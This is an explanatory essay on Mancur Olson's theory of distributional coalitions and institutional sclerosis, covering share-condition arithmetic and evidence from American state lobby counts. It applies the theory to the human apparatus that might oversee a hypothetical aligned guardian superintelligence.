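# Interest-group accumulation in long-stable societies and under a guardian superintelligence

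## Olson's theory, the guardian scenario and the argument that joins them

Interest-group accumulation is the gradual build-up of lobbies, cartels, unions and professional bodies in a society at peace. Each group defends some advantage for its members. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that long-stable societies tend to accumulate such groups, which eventually slow a society's growth and reduce its ability to adapt. He argued that usually only a war, a revolution or a foreign occupation removes them.

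Olson's theory bears on a hypothetical future in which an artificial intelligence far more capable than people protects civilisation so well that wars and revolutions stop. People would presumably want to instruct the machine and check on it, and would set up offices, firms and rules to do so. If Olson was right, those offices might attract the kind of group he described, and nothing would remain to dislodge it. This conclusion depends on a chain of claims. Economists have studied some of them for decades, but nobody can yet study the others directly.

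### Why small groups organise and large ones do not

Olson (1932–1998) grew up on a farm in North Dakota, took his doctorate at Harvard and taught at the University of Maryland from 1969 until his death. David Henderson's biography for Econlib covers three of his books. The last, *Power and Prosperity*, was published posthumously in 2000 and is about how governments help or hurt prosperity. The first, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), grew out of his dissertation. In that book, Olson asked when people who share an interest will act on it.

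The usual answer at the time was that they generally will. McLean's obituary essay *Good government* (1998) illustrates this with an example from Arthur Bentley, whose 1908 textbook set out the "pluralist" view of lobbying. American cities often required heavy wagons to have wide tyres, to protect the pavements. Bentley expected the hauliers to resist such rules but lose, because the other side represented the great mass of taxpayers, even though most taxpayers were indifferent. In Olson's theory, that indifference is why a large group like the taxpayers tends not to act on its shared interest.

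A tariff on imported steel shows why. A handful of producers want it, but it would raise the price for everyone who buys a car or a refrigerator, and the buyers would lose more in total than the producers gained. The buyers have millions of votes, but each has little reason to campaign against the tariff. Economists call a tariff, or its defeat, a public good for the group that wants it, because if anyone in the group benefits, nobody can feasibly exclude the rest. A buyer who campaigns for a weekend gives up her own time and receives a tiny fraction of the benefit. If the other buyers win without her, she pays the lower price anyway. So she stays at home, and the other buyers do too. This is the free-rider problem, the temptation to let others work for a benefit one will receive regardless.

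The producers face the same temptation in a much weaker form. Olson explained in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) that each member of a group of identical members gets an equal share of the benefit of whatever it does for the group, which is a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. A tenth of the gain from a steel tariff may well cover the cost of a lobbyist. The ten firms can also see which of them has failed to pay, and can bargain about it.

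Olson sorted groups by these two features. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone, so the group will probably get what it wants. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members to notice who is shirking, and the group may or may not get what it wants. In a "latent" group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else. The steel producers are a privileged or intermediate group, and the steel buyers are a latent group.

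One objection is that a sensible buyer would reason, "if I stay at home, everyone will." Olson replied that in a large group nobody notices one missing contributor, so nobody changes plans because of it. Similarly, a wheat farmer does not limit his planting for fear that other farmers will copy him, although they all suffer when they all plant more. Another objection is that people also act out of loyalty and conviction. Olson answered that states can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and the need for law and order, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

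Many large groups do organise, and Olson argued that they do so through selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who do not. A union can make membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association offered its members help against malpractice suits and a journal that doctors needed, and Olson saw its political strength as a by-product of those services. McLean gives a British example from 1998, when about one million of roughly 46 million consumers belonged to the Consumers' Association. Most of those members had joined to get its magazine, *Which?*, although public libraries also stocked it. Selective incentives are easier to arrange for people who already have a profession or a secure position. Olson observed that physicians and lawyers usually organised before labour unions emerged, and that the unemployed have organised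 nowhere.

Small groups have an advantage mainly on narrow issues. An industry tends to win on matters that concern it alone, because it is often the only organised group involved. Business as a whole is a large latent group like any other, and Olson noted that it had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of social welfare law. His theory predicts many narrow victories on questions that few outsiders follow.

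### From lobbies to nations

*The Rise and Decline of Nations* extended this reasoning about single groups to their effect on a whole economy over time. Economists could already attribute growth to investment and new technology, but Olson thought these were only its immediate sources, and he wanted to explain what produced them.

*Explaining the rain*, Heckelman's review of the book's record after 25 years, explains how the first work leads to the second. Faster growth is itself a public good, so a group that campaigned for it would pay for the whole campaign and receive only a small share of the gain. A group that campaigns for a subsidy to its own members keeps the subsidy, while others bear most of the damage, so this kind of group is more likely to form. Olson called it a distributional coalition, meaning an organised group that gains mainly by winning a larger share of what society produces,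 at the expense of the rest. In *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, a Resources article he based on the new book, he compared these groups to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop, who break more than they carry off. He made an exception for encompassing organisations, whose members make up so much of society that they bear a large part of any loss they cause. His usual example was the broad union and employer federations of Scandinavia.

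Interest groups form slowly, because selective incentives are hard to devise and the right leader and occasion may take decades to appear. Once a group exists, it rarely disbands, because its officers have jobs and influence to protect. The number of groups therefore rises for as long as nothing destroys them. Olson called the result institutional sclerosis, in which accumulated coalitions slow a society's growth and adaptation. He used it to explain why Britain, long stable and uninvaded, had grown slowly, and why Germany and Japan had boomed after 1945.

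Olson drew nine "implications" from the theory, and Heckelman singles out the three that Olson emphasised most. The second implication is that stable societies accumulate organisations for collective action. The fourth is that these organisations on balance reduce efficiency and income and make politics more divisive. The seventh is that they slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources to new uses. Heckelman judges the evidence since then mostly favourable, though only a handful of studies tested the second implication directly. McLean found the book too deterministic, given how quickly New Zealand and Britain confronted some of their entrenched groups in the years around its publication. Woodruff (2001), in a hostile review of Olson's last book, dismissed the account of Germany and Japan as absurd.

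Woodruff also noticed that if democracies amplify the best-organised voices, and those voices are mostly selfish, a benevolent dictator begins to look attractive. Olson resisted that conclusion, which was reasonable while every available dictator was a human being with relatives, cronies and a limited lifespan. A well-meaning superintelligent dictator would, at least in principle, have none of these.

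### The guardian scenario

The most useful concept for describing the guardian scenario is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans.

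The guardian superintelligence is a version of that last case. It is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than people and aligned with human purposes, that protects civilisation and has no rival. Its work would roughly match Bostrom's list of what a good singleton could prevent. Such a singleton could stop arms races in weapons capable of enormous destruction or extinction, and a race to colonise space that used up shared resources. It could keep one state or clique from using a technological lead to harm or rob everyone else. It might also steer humanity away from evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes.

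It would have no challenger because suppressing challengers is part of the definition. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they emerged. He listed the price as well. In a world of many states, one that stagnates may lose ground to its competitors or suffer an invasion. Its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may filter in, and a flourishing neighbour may inspire reformers at home. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives. (A good one, he added, might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself.)

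The guardian need not be a bureaucracy. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton must be as rigid and inefficient as large human organisations, and he imagined a machine that enforced a few background conditions and was otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. If sclerosis sets in under a guardian, it is more likely to develop among the humans than in the guardian itself.

Bostrom's note allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals, but it does not describe the offices through which they would do so. The following reasons for giving humans a role are inferences. People disagree about what "human purposes" are, so somebody would have to settle those disagreements and tell the guardian the result. The people who built the guardian could not be certain that they had got it right, and an error in something with no rival would be very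 hard to survive, so they would want to inspect it and keep a means of correcting it. Their grandchildren would want different things from it. Many people would also refuse to live under a power that answered to no one, however kind it was.

Humans would therefore instruct, audit and correct the guardian through an oversight apparatus made up of people, offices, firms and rules. It might include licensed auditors who examine the guardian's reasoning, councils that turn public decisions into instructions, contractors who supply the testing tools, and laws on who may do any of this. The guardian's principals, the people whose instructions it follows, might be a small council or the whole of humanity. The apparatus would stand between them and the guardian.

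### The seven premises

The argument that such an apparatus would go the way of Olson's stable societies runs as follows.

1. Narrow groups organise more readily than broad ones, and gain more by taking than by producing.
2. In stable societies such groups accumulate.
3. Their accumulation slows adaptation.
4. Upheaval (defeat, occupation, revolution or collapse that destroys the groups or their channels of influence) clears them away, and little else does.
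5. A guardian ends upheaval, and ends outside rivalry too.
6. The oversight apparatus holds benefits worth capturing.
7. Neither the guardian nor its principals would prevent the capture.

The conclusion is that the oversight apparatus would become slow and privileged, and would stay that way.

The first four premises are Olson's or close to his views. The fourth slightly overstates his position, because in Resources he also named gentler remedies, including freer trade, a shift of economic policy to larger jurisdictions, and the outright repeal of special-interest laws if the public came to accept his diagnosis. The fifth draws on Bostrom, though a guardian able to stop every violent revolution would not necessarily stop an election or a reform. The sixth and seventh are inferences from the scenario, and no published work appears to combine all seven.

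The conclusion depends on all seven premises. If the third is false, the apparatus might be privileged and still adapt quickly. If the fourth is false, ordinary politics could clear out the coalitions from time to time, and the loss of war would do no harm in this respect. The seventh may be the most open to doubt, because it requires that a machine far more capable than people either miss what the lobbyists around it are doing or see it and allow it. An argument with this many premises is also weaker than it seems when they are read one by one. If seven independent claims are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all are true is a little less than half; at 80 per cent each, it is about one in five. These premises are not independent, so the figures only illustrate how quickly doubt adds up.

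No guardian superintelligence exists. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton of some kind, but he called the question open. The first four premises can be tested against history, but the other three can be assessed only by reasoning about what an aligned machine would do and by analogy with cases such as long-unchallenged states and the human organizations that already oversee powerful institutions.

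## What a distributional coalition is, and when taking pays better than producing

The first premise is that narrow groups organise more readily than broad ones and gain more by taking than by producing. The free-rider problem explains the first part. Whether the second part holds depends mostly on how large a part of society the group makes up, and two short inequalities express the reasoning.

### The definition and its neighbours

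A distributional coalition gains mainly at the expense of the rest of society, as steel producers do when they win a tariff. If the same producers pooled their money to develop a better furnace, they would be acting as a productive association. They would gain by making steel more cheaply, and buyers could gain too.

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to hold back supply to raise the price. Olson treated cartels and lobbies as forms of distributional coalition. Neither needs anything like a majority. Olson (1986) pointed out in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms* that a cartel needs only to control the supply in one market, and a lobby needs only enough money to hire a lobbyist or help in a few campaigns.

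A ruling elite makes the decisions that a coalition can only press for. It may also have more to lose from a poorer country, which is why *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) credits even a secure autocrat with an "encompassing interest" in his domain.

Rent-seeking is the broader idea of pursuing rents, which are incomes above what a competitive market would pay, secured by a privilege or barrier. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that the harm done by a tariff or a monopoly includes the effort people spend on getting it, much as the harm done by theft includes the burglar's time and the householder's locks. Anne Krueger named the activity in 1974, in an article on firms competing for import licences. A single company can seek rents, whereas a distributional coalition is an organisation that lives largely by rent-seeking and has to overcome its own free-rider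 problem before it can start. Rosser writes in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view* that Olson rarely used the term "rent-seeking", although his 1965 book foreshadowed the theory and he later acknowledged the kinship more openly.

### The share condition

Suppose that a group's members receive a share *s* of national income, and that any loss to society falls on people in proportion to their incomes. The group wins a transfer *G* from everyone else, and the transfer makes society as a whole poorer by *L*. The group gains *G* and bears *sL* of the loss, so the transfer pays as long as

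*G* > *sL*.

Taking pays for a group with a share *s* of national income as long as society's loss is less than 1/*s* times the group's gain. A group with 1 per cent of national income comes out ahead until society loses a hundred times what the group gains.

Now suppose that the group could pay a cost *C* for some general improvement that raises society's income by *B*. It would bear the whole cost and receive only its share of the benefit, so the improvement pays only if

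*sB* > *C*.

In 1986, Olson did the calculations for a group with 1 per cent of national income and for a group with half. For the 1 per cent group to gain by bearing the cost of something that benefits society as a whole, the benefit to society would have to be more than a hundred times the cost.

Suppose a society with an income of 1,000 faces two proposals. One is a privilege that would transfer 2 to the group and cost society 100. The other is a reform that would cost the group 2 and bring society 100.

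| Group's share of income | Privilege | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 − 1 = +1, so it takes it | 1 − 2 = −1, so it refuses |
| 50 per cent | 2 − 50 = −48, so it refuses | 50 − 2 = +48, so it pays for it |

The narrow group accepts a privilege that leaves everyone else 101 poorer and turns down a reform worth a net 98 to society. Its members need not be greedier than the large group's.

A group with one lobbyist may have to choose between seeking a transfer to itself and seeking an improvement that benefits the whole society. If the same effort could win either, the group gains more from the transfer when *G* > *s*(*B* + *L*), where *G* is the transfer, *s* is the group's share of society's income, *B* is the value of the improvement to society and *L* is society's loss from the transfer. With a transfer of 2, a loss of 20 and an improvement worth 50, the transfer is better for any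 group whose share is below about 2.9 per cent. Most trade associations probably have a smaller share than that, and the auditors of a guardian superintelligence would have a far smaller one. Ten thousand auditors on average incomes, in a population of ten billion, would receive a millionth of the world's income, so they could profit from a privilege even if it cost the world nearly a million times what it gave them.

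Society loses more when every group seeks transfers. Suppose there are a hundred groups, each with an income of 10, or 1 per cent of the total, and each wins a transfer of 2 at a loss to society of 4. The transfers cancel out, because every group also pays for everyone else's. The losses add up to 400, so each group's income falls from 10 to 6. Yet a group that gave up its own privilege would lose 2 and recover 0.04, so none has a reason to do so first.

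The share in these formulas is a share of income-earning capacity, so counting members gives the wrong answer. Olson made this correction in reply to *Rise and Decline of Nations* (Gustafsson 1986), an article about Sweden named after Olson's book. The formulas also assume that losses fall in proportion to income, which is only an approximation. A steel tariff that drives the country's car makers out of business hurts steel producers more than most people, so they would have reason to stop sooner than the formulas predict.

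### Why the loss can far exceed the gain

The inequality gives the maximum damage a narrow group would tolerate, and the actual damage might be much smaller. If the government simply sent the group a cheque for 2, society would lose little beyond the burden of the extra tax. So the theory needs to explain why groups would choose wasteful ways of taking.

Olson's explanation in *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, his short 1990 book on Sweden, is that voters would reject open handouts to most organised groups, which are fairly prosperous and could not plead need. But the typical voter has little to gain from studying public affairs and so stays uninformed, which economists call rational ignorance. A privilege can therefore survive if it seems to benefit the whole nation or if hardly anyone notices it. Olson called such privileges implicit redistribution.

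Transfers to interest groups cost society more when they are disguised. Firms and workers who get their money through a protected price have to stay in the protected industry to collect it, which keeps labor and capital where they produce less. Part of the higher price also goes on materials and equipment, so society may spend many times what the group keeps. The rules that define who qualifies also make it harder to change production methods. Olson thought this might explain why Sweden, with its very large and visible transfers to poor people, was still richer than Britain or Argentina. He suspected that Britain and Argentina lost more through hidden transfers to people who were not poor.

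Gary Becker and other economists argued that politics should limit this kind of waste, because the people who pay for a privilege should fight it harder as its cost rises. In some versions of the theory, the two sides bargain until no waste remains. In the example above, the rest of society could pay the group 3 to drop the privilege, and everyone would be better off. Olson replied that the losers are usually consumers and taxpayers, who have no organisation to bargain for them and often do not know there is anything to bargain about. His reply seems right for obscure privileges with scattered victims, but it is less convincing when the losers have their own lobby, as car makers do when steel producers ask for a tariff. The worst waste should therefore occur on technical questions where only one side has organised.

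### Encompassing organisations

The group with half of national income is what Olson called an encompassing organisation. The fifth of his nine implications is that such an organisation has some incentive to make society more prosperous, and to keep the cost of anything it takes for its members as low as it can. It would still accept a transfer of 2 that cost society 3, since it would bear only 1.5 of that cost and come out 0.5 ahead. It would no longer gain once the cost to society reached twice the transfer.

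In Sweden, the union confederation LO represented a large part of the organised workforce, especially in the 1950s and early 1960s, and the Swedish Employers' Federation represented most of the country's business. In Britain, by contrast, a single factory often had many unions (Olson 1982, quoted in Greenspun 2009, *How Rich Countries Die*).

A booming car industry, for example, could afford to pay well above the normal rate for a given skill, and a union of car workers alone would demand it. At that wage, car makers would hire fewer people than they otherwise would, and the workers they did not hire would look for jobs elsewhere and pull wages down there. A union that represented every worker in the country would count those losses, so it would want roughly equal pay for equal skill across all industries.

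Organisations this large are hard to form because the free-rider problem is worst for them. In Sweden the state helped them form. *Still Corporatism in Scandinavia?* (Blom-Hansen 2000) surveys research showing that Swedish governments in the 1920s and 1930s pushed the labour movement to centralise, partly by threatening to regulate its internal decisions and partly by offering it influence over policy. In 1934 Sweden also chose an unemployment insurance system run through the unions, which gave workers a selective incentive to join.

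The evidence that encompassing organisations perform better is mixed. Olson cited two studies, by Lars Calmfors and John Driffill and by Bradford DeLong and Lars Jonung, which found that unemployment was lower where organisations were encompassing and where markets were competitive than in the cases in between. But Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, looked for a similar U-shaped pattern between union membership and growth in rich countries and found it only for the 1960s, and only when they included Spain and Portugal, whose high union membership came under authoritarian governments. Gustafsson argued that Sweden grew strongly between 1870 and 1970 although many of its distributional coalitions were well organised, and he credited a large political party more than the unions or the employers. Olson accepted the point about the party but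 said that it fitted his theory, because a party that hopes to win a majority is itself encompassing.

Olson was already cautious about encompassing interest groups in 1982, and by 1986 he could explain more clearly how they go wrong. The car workers' branch of a national union still gets the whole benefit of a higher wage in its own industry and bears only a small part of the loss, so the share condition applies to it as it would to a separate union. Branches also help choose the national leaders, and can refuse to support candidates who won't let them set their own wages or lobby for their own industry. A large party in a winner-takes-all system is better protected against this, because a faction that leaves to campaign for a car tariff will not win the presidency, whereas a union branch can get what it wants without winning a national vote.

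Small groups outside the encompassing organisation cause another problem, because they benefit from its restraint while showing none themselves. Its members may eventually tire of this and split up. A government could outlaw breakaway groups, but Olson did not see how it could stop members from forming caucuses inside the organisation without abolishing freedom of association. He titled his 1995 article on the countries that had once looked like exceptions *The Devolution of the Nordic and Teutonic Economies*.

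Olson's Swedish evidence for this process was thin at first. The economist Assar Lindbeck had told him in conversation that LO supported government bailouts of shipbuilding which did nothing for Swedish workers as a whole, and Olson presumed that LO's shipbuilding branches were behind this support. Later events fitted his account better. In 1991 the employers' confederation withdrew its several thousand representatives from the boards of public agencies. Its chairman said that Sweden's powerful organisations, including employers' associations, had won benefits for their members at the expense of the common good. In 1993 a government commission under Lindbeck blamed the country's economic crisis largely on the institutions of the Swedish model. Neither source was neutral, since the employers wanted a different system and Lindbeck had held this view for years. *Sea change in collectivist view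 of democracy* offers another explanation, tracing the collapse of Sweden's centralised wage bargaining to a global economic crisis in the 1970s, which weakened the interests that unions and employers had shared.

Either way, formal breadth is not enough. A council representing all of humanity before a guardian would be as encompassing as an organisation can be, but its committees could still behave like the car workers' branch.

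### Three hard cases

A medical licensing body examines doctors and bars those who fail. Patients cannot easily judge a surgeon for themselves, so the examination produces something they need. The same body might also cap the number of training places, or turn away foreign doctors who could pass the examination. Those rules raise the incomes of doctors already in practice, while patients face higher fees and longer waits. Under the definition, the examination is clearly producing and the restrictions are clearly taking. A rule that adds a year to medical training is harder to classify, because it might improve care a little and also keep out many competitors. Classifying it requires an estimate of both effects, and the people best placed to make one are doctors, who have a stake in the result.

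It is unclear what "mainly" means for an organisation such as a safety inspectorate. Suppose one boiler inspection a year costs 5 and prevents accidents worth 50, while a second costs 5 and prevents accidents worth 1. The inspectors will probably defend both, because their jobs depend on both. Together the inspections cost 10 and prevent accidents worth 51, so the inspectorate is not a distributional coalition. But campaigning to keep the second inspection would still be distributional behaviour. It often makes more sense to apply Olson's test to a particular rule than to a whole organisation.

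A group that sincerely believes its privilege serves the public can still be a distributional coalition, because the definition doesn't mention motives. If anything, a sincere group is better at the disguise that implicit redistribution requires, because its members don't have to pretend. But members who care about the public purpose might give up the privilege if someone showed them that it did harm, and Olson thought that ideas influence policy. He compared citizens with no stake in a question to jurors, who lose nothing by being fair. Professionals, though, have the most at stake in decisions about their own pay and job security, and he expected intellectuals to be as self-interested as anyone else in those decisions.

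### Groups that supply trust, information or standards

The best-known opposing view comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. His *Making Democracy Work* (1993) compared Italy's regional governments and found that they worked better in regions with many choral societies, football clubs and other associations. He argued that people who join such groups learn to trust one another and cooperate, and that they carry these habits into politics and business. On this view, a country with many associations should be better governed and more prosperous, whereas Olson would expect it to be sclerotic. Economists have since tested the two views against each other across countries.

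Part of the disagreement is about which groups to count. A choir has no use for a tariff, so Olson's theory gives no reason to fear it. A harder problem is that the benefits Putnam described can also make taking easier. In a town where people trust one another, neighbours can easily agree to build a flood wall, but local contractors can also easily rig the bids for it, since each expects the others to keep their word. A trade association that publishes prices helps small firms plan, but it also helps cartel members see who is undercutting them. A technical standard lets one firm's parts fit another's, but established firms may write it so that a newcomer's parts do not fit.

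One organisation can therefore work both to raise output and to claim a larger share of it, using the same staff and dues, which makes distributional coalitions hard to measure. Lane and Ersson asked how anyone could identify such a coalition or assess its influence, and they had to rely on union membership and centralisation to measure the structure of interest groups. Neither measure shows how a union divides its work between the two aims.

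It also makes coalitions hard to remove. A reformer who abolished the American Medical Association to end its lobbying would also lose its journal.

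## Why coalitions would accumulate with time, and whether they do

The second premise is that narrow groups accumulate. If they gain by organising, a society at peace should have more of them every decade, unless they die about as fast as they form. Olson's version, his second implication, applies to "stable societies with unchanged boundaries". Boundaries matter because a cartel or a lobby controls only one territory. When a country joins a free-trade area, its steel producers face foreign rivals who never joined their agreement, so the producers have to organise again on a larger scale.

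### How groups build up

Suppose the taxi drivers of a city would all gain if the council stopped issuing new licences. Somebody has to devise a selective incentive, a benefit only members get, such as cheap insurance or a shared booking line, and persuade enough drivers that it will work. Few people volunteer, because this is a lot of unpaid work for others. The council also has to be willing to listen, so decades may pass before the drivers organise.

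A small chance each year adds up, though. A group with a 2 per cent chance of organising in any given year has about an even chance of doing so within 35 years, and an 87 per cent chance within a century.

Once the drivers have an association, keeping it going is much easier than starting it. A driver who resigns loses his insurance, so he stays even if he no longer cares about licences, or if the council conceded years ago. An organisation can therefore outlive its first purpose. The charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio, and took up birth defects once vaccines had nearly ended the disease in the United States. It was not a distributional coalition, but the staff of a trade association also want to keep their jobs, so they have the same reason to find it a new purpose.

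Olson's third implication, however, is that small groups' advantage in organising shrinks with time, though it does not disappear. Ten firms can organise quickly, ten thousand shopkeepers take longer, and consumers may never manage it. Most organised groups will therefore be small early in a period of stability, and broader ones will form later. If Olson was right, a very long peace might produce groups broad enough to resist the narrow ones.

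The American record fits this only in part. Holyoke, in *Ages of Organisation*, notes that trade and professional associations emerged decades before most citizen groups, as Olson would expect. Most labour unions emerged earlier still, which he would not expect if unions count as mass organisations, although the first American unions were mostly local societies of skilled craftsmen. In recent decades the broad groups have stopped catching up. The political scientists Virginia Gray and David Lowery studied who registers to lobby American state governments. Their paper *The institutionalization of state communities of organized interests* found that the range of interests stayed much the same between 1980 and 1997, while the share of "institutions" (single hospitals, universities or companies that lobby for themselves) rose markedly. Boehmke's *The Initiative Process and the Dynamics of State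 Interest Group Populations* (2008) used the same registers and found that states without ballot initiatives had 48 membership groups for every 100 institutions in 1990 and 34 in 1997.

### A model of formation and dissolution

A simple model shows what accumulation depends on. It is an illustration and not Olson's own. Suppose that *f* new groups form each year, that each group has a chance *d* of dissolving in any peaceful year, and that upheavals come at a rate of *u* a year and remove every group. The average group then lasts 1/(*d* + *u*) years, so the long-run average number of groups is

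*f* / (*d* + *u*).

The results below are for two new groups a year and an average of one upheaval every fifty years (*f* = 2, *u* = 0.02).

| Chance of dissolving in a peaceful year | Average number with upheavals | Average number without |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 17 | 20 |
| 1 per cent | 67 | 200 |
| 0 | 100 | No limit: two more every year |

Ending upheaval multiplies the average by 1 + *u*/*d*. The increase is large only if groups usually last longer in peacetime than the gap between upheavals. A guardian that abolished war would triple the number of groups in the middle row but add only a fifth in the top row.

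The death rate also determines how long the build-up takes. A society that starts with no groups and loses 1 per cent of them a year has about 79 after fifty years of peace and 126 after a hundred, and the number is still rising. At 10 per cent a year, the number levels off within a generation. A society with fifty years of peace would then have about as many groups as one with two hundred, so Olson's theory depends on groups dissolving slowly.

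### Counts across countries

Olson used union membership to measure accumulation and found more of it in older American states. In *Industry Characteristics And Interest Group Formation*, Kennelly and Murrell compared 75 industrial sectors in ten countries. They noted that few studies had looked directly at why more groups form in some places than in others.

The first such study, Peter Murrell's *An examination of the factors affecting the formation of interest groups* (1984), compared interest-group activity across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and tested many possible causes. Only three held up in every test: a country's population, how decentralised its government was, and how long ago it had modernised. Murrell took the last of these as support for Olson's claim that groups accumulate gradually. Olson also claimed that destroying groups leaves a country with fewer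 of them, but Murrell's tests of that claim gave conflicting results, so he advised readers to stay agnostic about it.

The difference matters because a country can modernise early and have an upheaval much later. Germany and Japan both industrialised in the nineteenth century and lost a war in 1945. A country that modernised early may have more groups because organising takes a long time, whether or not an upheaval interrupted it. The OECD also had only 24 members in 1984, which is a small sample for separating the effects of a dozen causes.

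Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2007), in *Determinants of Interest Group Formation*, used a panel of countries observed at several dates. They found that stability seemed to help groups form, as did a country's size, diversity, socioeconomic development and political system. This is the better evidence for Olson's second implication, since it concerns stability itself. The two studies agree about size but not about politics, since Murrell had confidently rejected every feature of the political system he tested. Neither result shows whether the number of groups keeps rising while peace lasts or eventually levels off.

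Murrell argued that in a larger country each group is a smaller and more uniform part of the whole, so its members can more easily agree on a narrow demand. A guardian's oversight apparatus serving the entire world would presumably face more such groups than any national government has.

### Turnover and crowding in the American states

The strongest objection to the premise comes from Gray and Lowery, who borrowed a theory from biology. They thought that a state could support only so many lobbies, just as an island can feed only so many animals of one kind. In *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation*, they concluded that a state's environment tightly limits the size, make-up and potential influence of its interest-group population. In their model, "area" is the supply of potential members, which they often measure by the size of the state's economy. "Energy" is whatever gives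 groups a reason to lobby, such as government activity or close party competition. "Stability" is freedom from sudden shocks, which they have measured by the years since statehood or since the end of the Civil War.

In theory, crowding limits how many interest groups accumulate. Nownes and Bell explain the process in *Can the Red Queen Help?* When a kind of group is new, its founders spend much of their effort explaining what it is for. Each additional group makes the kind more familiar, so more people start similar ones. Once there are many, they compete for the same members and donors, so fewer new groups start and more old ones fold. Ecologists call this density dependence.

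Crowding can be added to the model by assuming that new groups form more slowly as the field fills, and stop forming when there are *K* of them. The long-run average becomes *f*/(*d* + *u* + *f*/*K*), so crowding has the same effect on the average as adding *f*/*K* to the death rate. With room for 100 groups and a 1 per cent chance of dissolving, ending upheaval raises the average from 40 to 67, compared with a rise from 67 to 200 without crowding. Even if groups never dissolved, their number would stop rising at 100.

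At first sight, the evidence on turnover is worse for Olson than the evidence on crowding. Gray and Lowery, in *The demography of interest organization communities*, compared six states in 1980 and 1990 and found that organisations often left the lobbying register. In Boehmke's data for all fifty states, the average state had 587 registrations in 1990. By 1997, 352 of those had gone and 454 new ones had arrived. If groups left at a constant rate, about 11 per cent left each year. With *d* = 0.11, ending upheavals that come once every fifty years would raise the number of groups by only 18 per cent.

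That figure overstates how fast groups die, because an organisation can leave the register and carry on, as a hospital does when it stops lobbying. Boehmke adds that membership groups and associations often perish when they leave, but that institutions, which had the highest exit rates, do so less often. *Mayflies and Old Bulls* (Anderson, Newmark and colleagues, 2021) also found institutions markedly less persistent than membership groups and associations. Institutions matter less to Olson's argument, since a single hospital has no free-rider problem to overcome. Membership groups in states without ballot initiatives left at about 8 per cent a year. At that rate, the gain from ending upheaval would be about a quarter.

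An average exit rate can also hide a durable minority. Suppose that nine out of ten new groups have a 20 per cent chance of dissolving each year, and the tenth has a 0.5 per cent chance. With upheavals every fifty years, this society has about 16 groups on average, half of them durable, and around 10 per cent dissolve in a peaceful year, much like the American exit rate. Without upheavals, it ends up with 49 groups, 40 of them durable. So the number of groups can triple despite high turnover, if a few groups last for a very long time.

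It is uncertain whether real lobbies divide in this way. Gray and Lowery thought that younger groups probably leave faster. The political scientist Kay Schlozman, whose figures Boehmke cites, compared groups in Washington in 1960 and 1980 and found that business and professional associations survived better than public interest groups. But Anderson and colleagues found for-profit interests no more persistent in the states than not-for-profit ones. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow individual groups for many decades, but most data sets on the states cover only one year, or two years about a decade apart, as Holyoke (2019) pointed out in *Dynamic state interest group systems*.

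The case for crowding has weaknesses too. Gray and Lowery's six-state study found that crowding affected how many groups left but had little effect on how many arrived. When Gray and Lowery used newer and fuller data in *The expression of density dependence in state communities of organized interests* (2001), they got sharply different results. Boehmke found that states with more groups than expected lost membership groups faster, but found no clear effect on institutions or associations. Nownes and Bell nevertheless consider the support strong, citing studies of gay rights groups, labour unions and local environmental groups. Lowery, Gray and Cluverius (2015), in *Temporal Change in the Density of State Interest Communities*, raised the more basic difficulty that much of the evidence compares different states at one date, and it is unclear what such comparisons imply about growth over time.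 For example, California may have fewer lobbies per dollar of income than Hawaii without being near its limit.

### Later counts, and what drives them

The later counts do not suggest that the number of groups has reached a ceiling. Gray, Lowery and colleagues (2012), in *When Reds are Redder and Blues are Bluer*, reported between 191 groups (Hawaii) and 2,106 (California) for 1997, and between 297 (Hawaii) and 2,961 (Texas) for 2007. The total for all states rose by about half, from 34,490 registrations in 1997 to 52,147 lobbying clients in 2007, while the American economy grew by roughly a third in real terms. The exact increase is uncertain because different people compiled the two lists. The law may also affect who registers. Strickland (2014) found more registered groups where states defined lobbyists more broadly, although Lowery and Gray, in *How some rules just don't matter*, had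 found little sign that regulation reduced the numbers.

The data after 2007 are patchy. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interest Group System*, an undated encyclopedia entry, gives over 3,000 groups for New York and barely 300 for Hawaii and Alaska. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of groups in all the states for 2025 or 2026.

The timing of the growth is harder for Olson to explain than its size. Strickland (2021), in *A Quiet Revolution in State Lobbying*, used archives to show that relatively few groups lobbied state legislators before the 1960s or 1970s, when their numbers began to rise rapidly. By then, most of these states had been at peace for about a century. Steady accumulation since 1865 should have filled their capitals with lobbyists much sooner. Strickland attributes the rise partly to the transformation of state government. Higher spending went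 with more groups overall, although he could not detect the effect in most individual states. Murrell, however, found that larger government no longer seemed to produce more groups once he allowed for influence running in both directions.

Political rules can also change the number of interest groups quickly. Mississippi adopted the ballot initiative in 1992, and its registered groups rose from 107 in 1990 to 301 in 1997, which Boehmke attributes largely to the new procedure. Gray and colleagues conclude from such findings that lobbies more often turn up because a legislature is already considering something that affects them. They read Olson as assuming that lobbies arrive when they please and take the policies they want.

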